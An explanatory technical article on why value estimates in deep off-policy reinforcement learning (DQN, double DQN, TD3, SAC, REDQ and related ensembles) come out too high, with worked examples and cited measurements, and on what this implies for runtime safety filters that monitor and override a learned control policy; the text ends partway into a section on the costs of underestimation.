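# Overestimation and instability in deep off-policy reinforcement learning, and what a safety filter can assume about the policy

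## What do off-policy reinforcement learning and a safety filter each do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in every situation. In off-policy learning, the program learns about one policy from data collected by other policies, including earlier versions of its own. "Deep" before either term means that neural networks store what the program has learned.

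A safety filter is a separate mechanism between the task policy, which is trained to do the job, and the machine that the policy controls. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would lead to failure, such as a collision.

The designer of a safety filter must decide what to assume about the learned policy beneath it. One option is to assume nothing. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes existing filters as taking this "zero-confidence" view of learned components, and argues that it is much too conservative for a robot that cannot do its task without learned perception. The filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) instead uses a running score, from 0 to 1, of how much to trust the task policy at the moment. Choosing between these approaches requires some knowledge of how the policy is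 trained and where training can go wrong.

### Learning values from experience

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Murphy (2025), gives the standard model. At each time step, the environment is in some state s. The learner takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return the learner can expect if it takes a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If the learner knew the Q-values of the best possible policy, it could follow that policy by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

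The learner has to estimate these values, and it does so by means of a relation known as Bellman's equation. For the best policy, the value of an action equals, on average, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

A Bellman backup computes the right-hand side from the current estimates and moves the estimate on the left towards the result.

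Murphy works through a small example in which three cells stand in a column with an exit at each end. The learner can move up or down. Moving into the lower exit pays a reward of 1, and every other move pays 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at 0. In the first episode (one run from a starting cell to an exit), the learner wanders until it steps down from cell 3 into the lower exit, and its estimate for "down in cell 3" becomes 1. In the second episode it steps down from cell 2 to cell 3, and the backup gives that move a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third episode the move down from cell 1 gets 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The choice of γ matters even in this small example. With γ = 0, only the step into the lower exit has any value. With γ = 1, the move up from cell 1 is worth 0 because it ends the episode at the exit that pays nothing. Every other move is worth 1 because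 the learner can still reach the lower exit, so the values in cells 2 and 3 don't distinguish up from down.

The learner computed the 0.9 for cell 2 from its own estimate for cell 3, not from a reward. This is called bootstrapping, which means training an estimate towards a target that contains another of the learner's own estimates. Bootstrapping allows learning after every step, without waiting for the end of the episode, but it also passes errors along. If the estimate for cell 3 had been 1.5, the backup would have given cell 2 a value of 1.35, although no sequence of moves in this world earns more than 1. In a world of three cells the error would not last, because the learner would soon step into the exit again and record the true reward. A robot may never be in exactly the same state twice, so it may not get the chance to correct an error this way.

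The example uses Q-learning, whose backup uses the best next action according to the current estimates, regardless of what the learner did next. This makes it off-policy, so the stored steps can come from older versions of the policy or from another controller's logs. Murphy contrasts it with SARSA, a related on-policy method whose target uses the next action the current policy takes, even when that action is an exploratory mistake. When the estimates are stored in a table, Q-learning provably converges to the correct values, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate.

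### From a table to a network

No table can hold every camera image or every combination of joint angles. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced the table with a neural network and trained it to play video games from the raw screen. Its algorithm, deep Q-learning, stores each step of experience as a record (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which pools records from many episodes. It trains the network on small random samples from this buffer, so each step can be used in many updates. Murphy explains that random sampling also helps stabilise training by breaking up the similarity between neighbouring moments. Most of the buffer comes from earlier versions of the policy, so only an off-policy method can learn from it.

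A network brings a difficulty that a table does not have. Changing its weights to correct the estimate for one state shifts the estimates for other states too, among them the next state, from which the target came. Murphy compares the result to a network "chasing its own tail". The deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015 reduced the problem with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the main one that serves only to compute targets. For a stored step the DQN target is

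y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q_target(s′, a′)

or simply y = r if the episode ended there. Training then reduces the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). Some versions copy the main network's weights across at intervals. Others blend them in continuously, keeping about 99.9 per cent of the old copy at each step. Either way the target network delays the feedback from estimates to targets without cutting it, since any error in the main network reaches the copy in the end. The maximum in the formula also favours whichever action the network happens to overrate, a cause of overestimation bias that double DQN, a later variant, tries to reduce by altering the target.

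### The actor-critic loop

Taking a maximum is easy when the actions are a handful of joystick moves. Steering angle and braking force vary continuously, and a search for the best combination at every update would be slow. Three widely used algorithms avoid the search by training a second network: deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), its successor twin delayed DDPG (TD3), and soft actor-critic (SAC). The actor chooses the actions and the critic estimates their Q-values. In outline, all three algorithms repeat the same loop:

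1. The actor chooses an action, with some randomness so that the learner tries new things, and the algorithm stores the resulting step in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored steps.
3. For each of them it computes a target r + γ · Q_target(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the actor, or in DDPG and TD3 a slow copy of the actor, would choose in s′. It moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards that target.
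4. It adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate for the actor's own choices in those states.
5. It moves the target network a small way towards the current critic.

DDPG's actor outputs one action for each state, while SAC's outputs a probability distribution over actions and is trained with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. TD3 and the usual form of SAC train two critics and use the lower of their estimates in the target. In all of these algorithms, the engineer sets the update-to-data ratio, which is the number of gradient updates per step of experience collected.

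The actor update matters most for anyone who plans to add a safety filter. It shifts the actor's weights towards actions the critic rates highly, without using rewards directly. The critic may rate an action highly because the action is good or because the buffer holds few examples of it. If the critic overrates hard acceleration near a wall, for example, the updates push the actor towards accelerating there. The error becomes apparent only when the learner tries this and the poor rewards enter the buffer. If training stops before then, the finished policy keeps the mistake.

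On-policy methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) update the actor using experience the current policy has just collected. They discard that experience after a few passes, so they need more of it than off-policy methods do. They use value estimates mainly as a baseline for judging how well the actions taken turned out, so they do not push the actor towards untried actions based on a critic's estimates.

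### The parts of a safety filter

In the loop above, a crash is only a low reward, which a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh. A safety filter instead treats a crash as a failure state that the system must never enter. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2024) describes the set of failure states with a margin function, a signed measure of the distance to failure that turns negative once failure has occurred. A positive margin does not guarantee that the system can stay safe. A drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it still has a positive margin, but no command can prevent the crash. The filter therefore has to act while the system can still avoid failure.

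A safety filter needs a safety monitor, which judges whether a proposed action is safe, and a fallback policy, which keeps the system safe when the filter overrides the task policy. An intervention rule connects the two and determines what the system does with each proposed action.

Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. Its fallback policy is full braking, which slows it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The task policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for the next control cycle, which lasts a tenth of a second. The monitor predicts that this would leave the car 27.99 metres from the obstacle, moving at 20.2 metres per second, with a stopping distance of 25.50 metres. Full braking would still work from there, so the filter allows the action. One cycle later, the task policy proposes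 the same acceleration. The monitor now predicts that the car would be 25.96 metres from the obstacle and need 26.01 metres to stop, so the filter rejects the action and brakes instead. The car stops about two and a half metres short of the obstacle.

If Δ(s, a) is the monitor's predicted margin, here the road left over after a full stop, the rule in the example is:

- apply the task policy's action a if Δ(s, a) ≥ 0;
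- apply the fallback policy's action otherwise.

Braking was certain to work at the moment of the override because the monitor had confirmed this one cycle earlier. The same reasoning carries over from each cycle to the next. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states that the system has to start in a state from which the fallback policy can keep it safe, and that the filter has to reject every action that fails the monitor's check. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proves a version of the result for any fallback policy, even a poor one, provided that the monitor accurately predicts whether that policy will succeed. A weak fallback policy restricts movement more. If the car's fallback were gentle braking at 4 metres per second squared, it would need 50 metres to stop from the same speed, and the filter would have had to step in long before the obstacle was 30 metres away.

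The proviso about accurate prediction matters. If the same car is on a wet road, where full braking achieves only 4 metres per second squared, but the monitor still assumes 8, it approves the first proposal at 30 metres as before, although the car can no longer stop in time. This is a false-safe error, which means judging an action safe when failure is already unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues therefore tie every guarantee to an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds practical requirements, including fresh estimates of the state with justified error bounds and corrective actions that the machine can carry out.

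A safety filter needs a fallback policy because blocking a bad action can itself be dangerous. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that a program that refuses to steer a car as it nears an obstacle at speed can cause the accident by doing nothing. They built filters for language-model agents in simulated driving and online shopping, each with a monitor and a fallback policy that can replace the agent's action. They trained both the monitor and the fallback policy with double deep Q-learning, so each filter contains a bootstrapped critic of its own.

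The car's monitor simulates the fallback policy and checks where the car ends up. Other monitors evaluate a function that gives the closest the system will come to failure after an action, assuming the best possible control from then on. Engineers can compute that function numerically for systems with up to about six continuous state variables, according to Hsu and colleagues. For systems with more variables, many use a learned approximation called a safety critic, which by itself provides no guarantee.

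Filters also differ in how they intervene. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most make an all-or-nothing choice, either replacing the action outright or solving for the nearest action that passes. In one example in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, the base filter instead mixes braking into the task policy's command at a fixed ratio once the stopping margin falls below a threshold. A known drawback of replacing the action outright is that control can flicker between the two policies, making the motion erratic, if the task policy keeps moving the system towards the edge of the safe region.

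### Three meanings of "reasonable"

The filter in the car example used no information about the task policy's reward, training or record, which is what makes a zero-confidence design possible. A designer may still hope that the policy is reasonable, but "reasonable" can refer to quite different properties.

A policy that collects a high return does its task well, but the return alone shows little about what the policy proposes near obstacles, particularly if a filter was correcting it all along. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites control studies in which a task policy unaware of its filter kept attempting unsafe actions and triggering overrides. For example, a driving policy could reach every destination on time only because the filter did the braking.

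A policy is reasonable in another sense if it seldom proposes unsafe actions. A policy that keeps a car parked meets this standard but never drives anywhere. The natural measure is the intervention rate, the share of time steps at which the filter overrides the task policy. Its accuracy depends on the monitor, since an overcautious monitor counts harmless proposals as unsafe, and one that makes false-safe errors lets dangerous proposals through uncounted.

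The word can also mean that the policy behaves in use as it did in tests. Such a policy can still be rather bad, but an engineer can plan around one that always brakes half a second late. This consistency is easy to lose. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* traces many subtle failures of learned perception to changes in the surroundings that the robot can't control, such as the weather. Even if the surroundings stay the same, a policy trained by the actor-critic loop can stop matching its test results, because each further round of training produces a different actor from the one tested.

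## Why do learned values come out too high?

A critic makes errors in both directions, but its estimates tend to come out too high because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate and then uses that same estimate as the action's value. The highest of several estimates probably ranks first partly because of an upward error. This effect is usually called the optimizer's curse or maximisation bias (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025, *Deep Double Q-learning*). It produces overestimation bias, which means that the critic's estimates systematically exceed the returns the policy obtains.

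### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose two actions are available in a state, both truly worth 0, and the estimate for each is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average. But three of the four equally likely combinations include a +1, so the higher of the two estimates averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, even though both actions are worth 0.

The general argument takes one line. Let a* be the action that is truly best, and suppose each estimate Q(a) equals the true value q(a) on average. The highest estimate can never be lower than the estimate for a*, so

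average of [ max over a of Q(a) ] ≥ average of Q(a*) = max over a of q(a)

The two sides are equal only if a* comes top every time.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the excess for a simple case. All m actions in a state have the same true value, and their errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −e and +e. On average, m random points cut an interval of length 2e into m + 1 equal gaps. The highest point lies one gap below the top, so its average error is

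e − 2e/(m + 1) = e(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With e = 1, the excess is 0.33 for two actions, 0.67 for five and 0.82 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of actions grows.

For errors of this kind, overestimation is worst when all actions are equally good. If one action is better than all the others by more than 2e, no error can make another action look better, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected robot navigation to be close to the worst case because many moves lead to about equally good places. They expected less bias in board games, where few moves are good.

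Independence is a strong assumption, since one network produces all the estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a theorem that doesn't require it. Suppose again that all m actions in a state are equally good, and that the errors in their estimated values sum to zero without all being zero. At least one error must then be positive, so the highest estimate must be too high. If the mean squared error is C, the excess is at least √(C/(m − 1)), or 1/3 when m = 10 and C = 1. The theorem involves no probabilities, so it applies whatever caused the errors.

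They illustrated this with an example without noise. Ten actions had the same true value, which varied smoothly from state to state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact values at a set of sampled states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. At almost every state, the highest of the ten fitted values was above the true value. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sampled point but had larger errors between them, and so overestimated more. A bigger network therefore won't necessarily reduce overestimation, because the extra flexibility can increase the errors in states the learner has not sampled.

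### How bootstrapping compounds the excess

Each Q-learning backup passes this excess on, multiplied by γ. With ten equally good actions, e = 1 and γ = 0.99, a single backup therefore raises the estimate by 0.99 × 0.82 = 0.81. The next backup, one step earlier in the episode, starts from a value that is already inflated and adds a fresh excess. If b is the inflation so far and c is the excess from each maximum, every backup replaces b with

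γ(b + c)

Starting from zero, the inflation is 0.81 after one backup, 1.61 after two, 2.41 after three and about 51 after a hundred. It stops growing when b = γ(b + c), which gives

b = γc/(1 − γ) = 0.99 × 0.82/0.01 ≈ 81

With γ = 0.9, the same errors would inflate values by only 7.4, compared with 81 at γ = 0.99. For scale, if no single reward exceeds 1, the largest possible return at γ = 0.99 is 100. This inflation has a limit, unlike value divergence, in which estimates grow far beyond any possible return.

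The figure of 81 holds only if the actions are equally good in every state along the way and their errors are independent, uniform and zero on average. Fresh errors of the same size must also enter at every backup, and the chain of backups must be long. Real tasks break most of these conditions. Thrun and Schwartz noted that a network's errors are generally not independent and that the effect of this is hard to quantify. If all the actions in a state share exactly the same error, taking the maximum adds no inflation. The zero average is also doubtful. *CARE-VI* (2026) models a critic's error as a systematic part, caused by limited data and an imperfect network, plus a random fluctuation from training. A negative systematic part could cancel some of the inflation. The 81 is best read as an example of how errors of size 1 can produce much larger inflation.

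Even if every maximum adds the same excess, some values are inflated more than others. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for entering a goal and 0 otherwise. The move into the goal ends the episode, so its target is just the reward and its learned value is correctly 1. With the numbers above, the move before it has a learned value of 0.99 × (1 + 0.82) = 1.80, and the one before that has 2.59. Their true values are 0.99 and 0.98. The learned values rise with distance from the goal, so maximizing them favors staying away from it.

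Thrun and Schwartz showed that this reversal occurs when γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). With five actions and errors of up to 0.05, the threshold is about 0.97. They tested the prediction on a simulated robot with five movements, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for a collision. Even the best method failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of the less successful networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. Later algorithms have learned much harder tasks at γ = 0.99, so the result is better read as a warning about the size of errors than as a general limit on γ.

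### How an actor produces the same bias

DDPG, TD3 and SAC train the actor to raise the critic's estimate, which amounts to a gradual search for the maximum over actions, even though they never compute that maximum. The search favors actions whose values the critic overestimates as well as actions whose true values are high.

Suppose an action is a single number a with true value −a², so the best action is 0. The critic's estimate is −a² + 0.4a, which is correct at a = 0, where the actor starts. The actor moves to a = 0.2, where the estimate peaks at 0.04 but the true value is −0.04. If the error had the opposite sign, the actor would move to a = −0.2, and the two values would again be 0.04 and −0.04. If both signs are equally likely, the critic's error averages zero at any fixed action, but the actor always ends at an action whose value the critic overestimates.

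Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved a general version for actors that output a single action per state. They compared two small updates of equal size to the same actor. One follows the critic's slope, as in real training, and the other follows the slope of the true values, which the learner doesn't know. Call the resulting actors A and B. The argument has three steps:

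1. The critic's average estimate for A is at least as high as its estimate for B, because A's update climbed the critic's slope.
2. The true value of B is at least as high as the true value of A, because B's update climbed the true slope.
3. If the critic does not underrate B on average, then the critic's estimate for A ≥ its estimate for B ≥ the true value of B ≥ the true value of A.

The critic's estimate for the actor that training produces is therefore at least as high as the true value. The condition in the third step matters because the argument does not cover a critic that starts well below the true values. The proof also gives only the direction of any bias, not its size, which could be zero. If the two updates can differ in size, the proof needs the stricter condition that the critic is correct on average along the whole path of B's update.

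The excess from one update may be tiny, but bootstrapping accumulates it here too. The critic still misses its target by some amount after each update, and Fujimoto and colleagues showed that its estimate for an action therefore includes the discounted sum of the misses from that action onward. If the critic is too high by 0.01 at every step, the estimate is 1 too high at γ = 0.99. They also described a feedback loop in which the actor moves towards an action that the critic overrates, and the critic's next targets then include that overestimate.

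### Measurements of estimated and obtained value

According to these arguments, a critic's estimates should differ from what its policy earns. In principle, the difference is simple to measure by running the policy and adding up the discounted rewards.

In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates with the returns it actually obtained on 49 Atari games, using the original settings and γ = 0.99. They trained on each game for 200 million frames and, at regular intervals, averaged the network's highest estimate over 125,000 steps of play. After training, they ran the learned policy and averaged the discounted return from each state it visited. Without bias, the two averages would agree at the end of training. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by widely varying amounts. The games were deterministic, so randomness in the environment could not have caused the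 overestimation.

The worst published examples were the games Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where scores fell as the value estimates rose sharply. The timing alone doesn't show which caused which, but a second set of runs gives stronger evidence that overestimation lowered the scores. These runs changed only the target, using a different network to evaluate the chosen action (double DQN), and learning in both games became much more stable. The Asterix score rose from 70 to 180 per cent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100.

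Double DQN still overestimates action values. A decade after it was introduced, Nagarajan and colleagues trained it on 57 Atari games, with five seeds per game. They compared the estimate for every action taken in completed test episodes with the return that followed. On average, the estimates were too high in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

The classic measurement for actor-critic methods comes from Fujimoto and colleagues in 2018. They trained DDPG for a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, which are walking tasks for one-legged and two-legged robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Throughout training, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes, in which the current policy started from states in the replay buffer. The estimates were clearly too high on both tasks. Because each comparison used the policy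 at that point in training, the results show how the gap developed.

Controlling the bias is still necessary in recent methods. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), the critic learns a distribution of possible returns, and the algorithm discards the largest values before computing a target. Performance was substantially worse without that step.

### Noise in the training targets

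Training targets fluctuate even in a deterministic task, where repeating an action in the same state always gives the same reward and next state. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) explains that the actor exploits small errors in the critic, and its choices shift as those errors change. The target for one stored step therefore differs from one update to the next. This variation affects the critic like noise in the data, and Özalp identifies it as a major source of overestimation.

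His analysis treats the critic's estimate for each action as a random quantity with spread σ. It assumes that large deviations are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer. The excess that one backup adds is then at most

(γ/2α̃) × average over s′ of [ max over a′ of σ²(s′, a′) ]

Here α̃ is large when the actor still spreads its choices widely and small when it concentrates on the actions the critic rates highest. Doubling the spread of the estimates quadruples the bound, and halving α̃ doubles it. A faster-learning actor corresponds to a smaller α̃, so the analysis links the bias to the actor's learning speed, an ordinary training setting. The bound is loose for very greedy actors because it grows without limit as α̃ approaches zero, while errors of at most e can never raise a maximum by more than e.

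To test the idea, Özalp built an algorithm that subtracts a multiple of the estimated spread from each target. He ran it on nine simulated control tasks with five seeds each, and compared the critic's predictions with the returns in test episodes. Larger multiples changed the critic's errors from positive to negative. This fits his account, but it doesn't show that fluctuating targets are the main cause, because subtracting any large enough amount would lower the estimates.

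Noisy targets can do more damage if the learner replays some stored steps more often than others. A common scheme favours steps on which the critic's error is large, since they seem to offer the most to learn. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) objects that a large error may simply reflect a noisy target. If the noise is upward on average, the scheme trains more often on the most inflated targets.

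### When the bias changes the policy

A critic's value estimates can be far too high and still lead to good decisions. Suppose a car is approaching a wall, and the true value of braking is 10 and that of accelerating is 8.

| | Brake | Accelerate | Action with the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 8 | Brake |
| Estimate with a uniform error of +80 | 90 | 88 | Brake |
| Estimate with errors of +1 and +4 | 11 | 12 | Accelerate |

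The small uneven error reverses the policy's choice, while the much larger uniform error leaves it unchanged. The policy chooses wrongly once it overestimates the value of accelerating by over 2 more than it overestimates the value of braking. A uniform error also doesn't affect the update of an actor with continuous actions, because that update depends on the critic's slope, which stays the same when a constant is added.

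The shift must also be uniform across states. If the critic overrates one state more than another, bootstrapping passes the difference back to the actions that lead to those states, as happened in the chain of moves towards the goal. Van Hasselt and colleagues thought the real danger was this false information about which states are better, since overestimation in practice differs between states and actions. In their own results, DQN slightly overestimated its returns in Pong but still played optimally.

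Some overestimation can help, because a learner that overrates an untried action will try it and may discover something useful. van Hasselt and colleagues distinguished overestimation from deliberate optimism, which adds a bonus to actions whose value is uncertain. Maximisation bias comes from the updates themselves and can inflate an estimate that the learner has no reason to doubt. In Özalp's experiments, the effect of subtraction depended strongly on the task. On Hopper, the final score rose from 1,132 with no subtraction to 3,364 with the strongest subtraction he tried. On HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, the same change cut the score from 14,490 to 7,603. Subtraction also makes the policy more cautious, so these scores do not measure the effect of the bias alone.

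Gao and colleagues point out that a downward correction can itself be uneven. If it grows with uncertainty, it penalises untried actions most, and a good one may be ranked below a familiar but worse one. Their numerical example doesn't quite show this. Two actions have true returns of 1 and 2, which are overestimated by 0.01 and 0.1 and then corrected downward by 0.01 and 0.5. The corrected estimates are 1.0 and 1.6, so the order is still right. The correction to the better action would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the order.

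The average gap between estimated values and actual returns is a poor predictor of what a task policy will propose near an obstacle. A critic may rank braking and accelerating correctly despite a large average gap, or rank them wrongly in the few states where the choice matters even if the average gap is almost zero. A safety critic that bootstraps from the best next action can have the same upward bias, and its inflated values can directly cause false-safe errors.

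## How far do second critics and ensembles remove the bias?

Since 2010, researchers have tried to reduce overestimation, first by using separate estimates to choose an action and to value it, and then by training ensembles of critics. The later methods usually remove the upward bias on standard benchmark tasks, but they often push the estimates below the true returns, which causes its own problems.

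### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two tables of estimates, Q_A and Q_B. For each step of experience, the learner picks one table at random to update. To update Q_A, it finds the best next action according to Q_A but takes that action's value from Q_B:

a* = the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a′)

y = r + γ · Q_B(s′, a*)

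To update Q_B, it swaps the roles of the two tables. In the earlier example, with two actions worth 0 and errors of +1 or −1, the higher estimate in Q_A averages 0.5. If the errors in Q_B are independent of those in Q_A, the chosen action's estimate in Q_B is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the bias disappears.

Double Q-learning can make the target too low, however. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, with the same errors as before. Q_A ranks them wrongly in one of the four equally likely combinations of errors, so the chosen action is worth 0.75 on average, and its estimate in Q_B has the same average. The correct target is 1, and ordinary Q-learning would average 1.25, so double Q-learning replaces an overestimate of 0.25 with an underestimate of the same size.

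Double DQN applies the idea to neural networks. It uses the target network that DQN already has as the second estimate:

a* = the action with the highest Q(s′, a′)

y = r + γ · Q_target(s′, a*)

This small change produced the improvement on Asterix in 2015. But the target network is an older copy of the main network, so they share many errors. Suppose the target network's error for each action is ρ times the main network's error, plus an independent part that averages zero. The target then keeps a fraction ρ of the original excess. With ten equally good actions and errors of up to 1, the excess falls from 0.82 to 0.41 if ρ is 0.5, but only to 0.74 if ρ is 0.9. This fits the overestimation that Nagarajan and colleagues still measured in double DQN.

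In an actor-critic, the equivalent target takes the next action from the current actor and its value from the target network:

y = r + γ · Q_target(s′, π(s′))

Using the target network as the second critic does little to remove the bias, because it is nearly identical to the current critic. If the target network keeps 99.9 per cent of its old weights at each update, those weights are about 1,000 updates old on average, which is a short time in a run of a million. The actor changes slowly too. The target network is therefore very likely to overrate the same actions as the current critic, so the correlation ρ between their errors is close to 1 and almost all of the bias remains. Fujimoto and colleagues gave this similarity as a reason for training two separate critics in TD3.

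### Taking the lower of two critics

TD3 starts its two critics from different random weights and uses the lower of their estimates in the target, a method known as clipped double Q-learning:

a′ = π_target(s′) + a small random disturbance

y = r + γ · min( Q_target,1(s′, a′), Q_target,2(s′, a′) )

The actor maximizes only critic 1's estimate. When it finds an action that critic 1 overestimates by chance, critic 2 will often give a lower value, and taking the minimum of the two keeps the excess out of the target. The lower estimate is cautious only where high values mean good outcomes, so a safety critic that estimates the probability of failure needs to take the maximum instead.

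The random disturbance, known as target smoothing, reduces the effect of narrow peaks in the critic's estimates. Suppose the critic overrates a narrow range of actions by 8, and the disturbed action falls inside that range one time in four. The target is then 2 too high on average instead of 8. Smoothing leaves an error that covers a wide range of actions almost unchanged. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, usually once for every two critic updates, so the critics can reduce an error before the actor moves towards it.

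The minimum lowers the estimates even when there is no bias to remove. For any two numbers,

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

Suppose two critics' estimates are each right on average, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. The minimum of the two equals their average minus half their absolute difference. The difference has a standard deviation of √2·σ, so its absolute size averages 2σ/√π, and the minimum is on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, below the true value. A shortfall accumulates through bootstrapping just as an excess does. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.56 at every backup would eventually lower the values by about 56. In practice, the actor's preference for overrated actions has the opposite effect, so the sign of the final error depends on which effect is larger.

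TD3's advantage over DDPG is an old result, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both the bias and the returns in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*. They trained both algorithms for a million steps on four simulated walking and running tasks, with five seeds each. The figures below are averages over the last ten evaluations.

| Task | DDPG: error of the estimates | TD3: error of the estimates | DDPG: return | TD3: return |
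|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +428 | −187 | 641 | 3,811 |
| HalfCheetah | +102 | −238 | 9,958 | 10,105 |
| Hopper | +315 | −23 | 1,712 | 3,197 |
| Walker2d | +391 | −82 | 2,063 | 4,360 |

TD3 underestimated values on all four tasks and obtained much higher returns than DDPG on three of them. On HalfCheetah, its estimates were less accurate than DDPG's, and the two returns were almost the same. Because TD3 also smooths its targets and delays its actor updates, the table does not isolate the effect of taking the minimum of two critics.

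### Errors that both critics share

The figure of 0.56σ assumes independent errors, which real critics don't have. TD3's two critics learn from the same stored steps and towards the same target y. They differ mainly in their starting weights. If ρ is now the correlation between their errors, the shortfall shrinks to

σ · √((1 − ρ)/π)

The shortfall is 0.40σ when ρ is 0.5 and 0.18σ when ρ is 0.9. If both critics overestimate by b on average, their minimum still overestimates on average when b exceeds the shortfall. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, b = 0.2 is enough to cause this.

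Both critics can make the same error because they train on the same target. If the target y is 3 too high for some stored step, training moves both critics towards the inflated value, and the error doesn't show up in the gap between them. Two networks of the same design may also extrapolate in similar ways to actions that the buffer barely covers. *CARE-VI* acknowledges that the difference between two critics cannot represent a fluctuation they share, so its algorithm sets a fixed minimum for its measure of uncertainty, which applies even when the critics agree exactly. This minimum can only cover shared errors of about the size its designers expected.

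The balance between the upward and downward effects is hard to predict. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, recorded the critic's error over ten runs of two simple extensions of SAC. The error varied notably between tasks, stages of training, and even seeds on the same task. They argue that no fixed penalty could keep the bias near zero given this variation.

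As the identity above shows, clipped double Q-learning subtracts half the gap between the two critics from their average, whatever the task. Later methods made the size of this correction adjustable.

### Ensembles with a setting for the bias

Maxmin Q-learning, published in 2020 for tasks with a limited set of actions, trains N critics. It takes the lowest estimate for each action and then the highest of these:

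y = r + γ · max over a′ of [ min over i of Q_i(s′, a′) ]

The number of critics controls the bias. The table shows the average error of the value that enters the target, before discounting, when actions are equally good and errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and +1.

| Critics (N) | Two actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.82 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.19 |
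| 4 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.40 |

With ten actions, four critics remove the bias almost exactly, but with two actions even two critics overcorrect slightly. The number of good actions changes from state to state within a single task, so a number of critics N that is right on average can still overestimate the values of some states and underestimate others. Errors that the critics share would also weaken the correction.

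Truncated quantile critics (TQC), also from 2020, allow finer adjustment. Each critic predicts a range of possible returns, represented by a fixed number of values. The algorithm pools the values from all critics, discards a fixed share of the highest ones and builds the target from the rest:

y = r + γ · (each pooled value that remains)

Suppose one critic predicts 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and another predicts 7, 9, 10, 13 and 21. The pooled average is 11. Discarding the highest value lowers it to 9.9, and discarding the two highest lowers it to 9.4. The number of discarded values controls the bias. But a high value may be a real possibility rather than an error. If a task occasionally gives a large reward by chance, discarding the highest values removes part of the true average.

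Randomized ensembled double Q-learning (REDQ) followed in 2021. It usually trains ten critics and takes the minimum over a small random subset of them, with a new draw for each update:

y = r + γ · min over the chosen critics of Q_target,i(s′, a′)

The size of the subset controls the bias. With a subset of two, the target is about as pessimistic on average as in TD3, however many critics the ensemble contains. The larger ensemble lets the algorithm make many more updates per step of experience, typically 20, because the actor follows the average of all ten critics, in which independent errors partly cancel.

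Comparisons that use REDQ as a baseline give mixed results. On Humanoid, a simulated walking task with 17 action variables, Cetin and Celiktutan's method reached a score of 5,000 more than nine times faster than SAC and 2.5 times faster than REDQ, so REDQ was between three and four times faster than SAC. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, ran REDQ for a million steps on six tasks with five seeds. Its scores were on average 6.6 per cent below TD3's and 0.5 per cent above SAC's. On Humanoid it scored 4,300 against SAC's 6,500. REDQ may well speed up early learning without raising the final score, although the two groups used different implementations, and Soffair and Katz averaged the best scores from each run rather than the last ones.

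### What underestimation costs

While the learner is still collecting experience, it tends to try overestimated actions and so correct their estimates, but it may never try an underestimated action.

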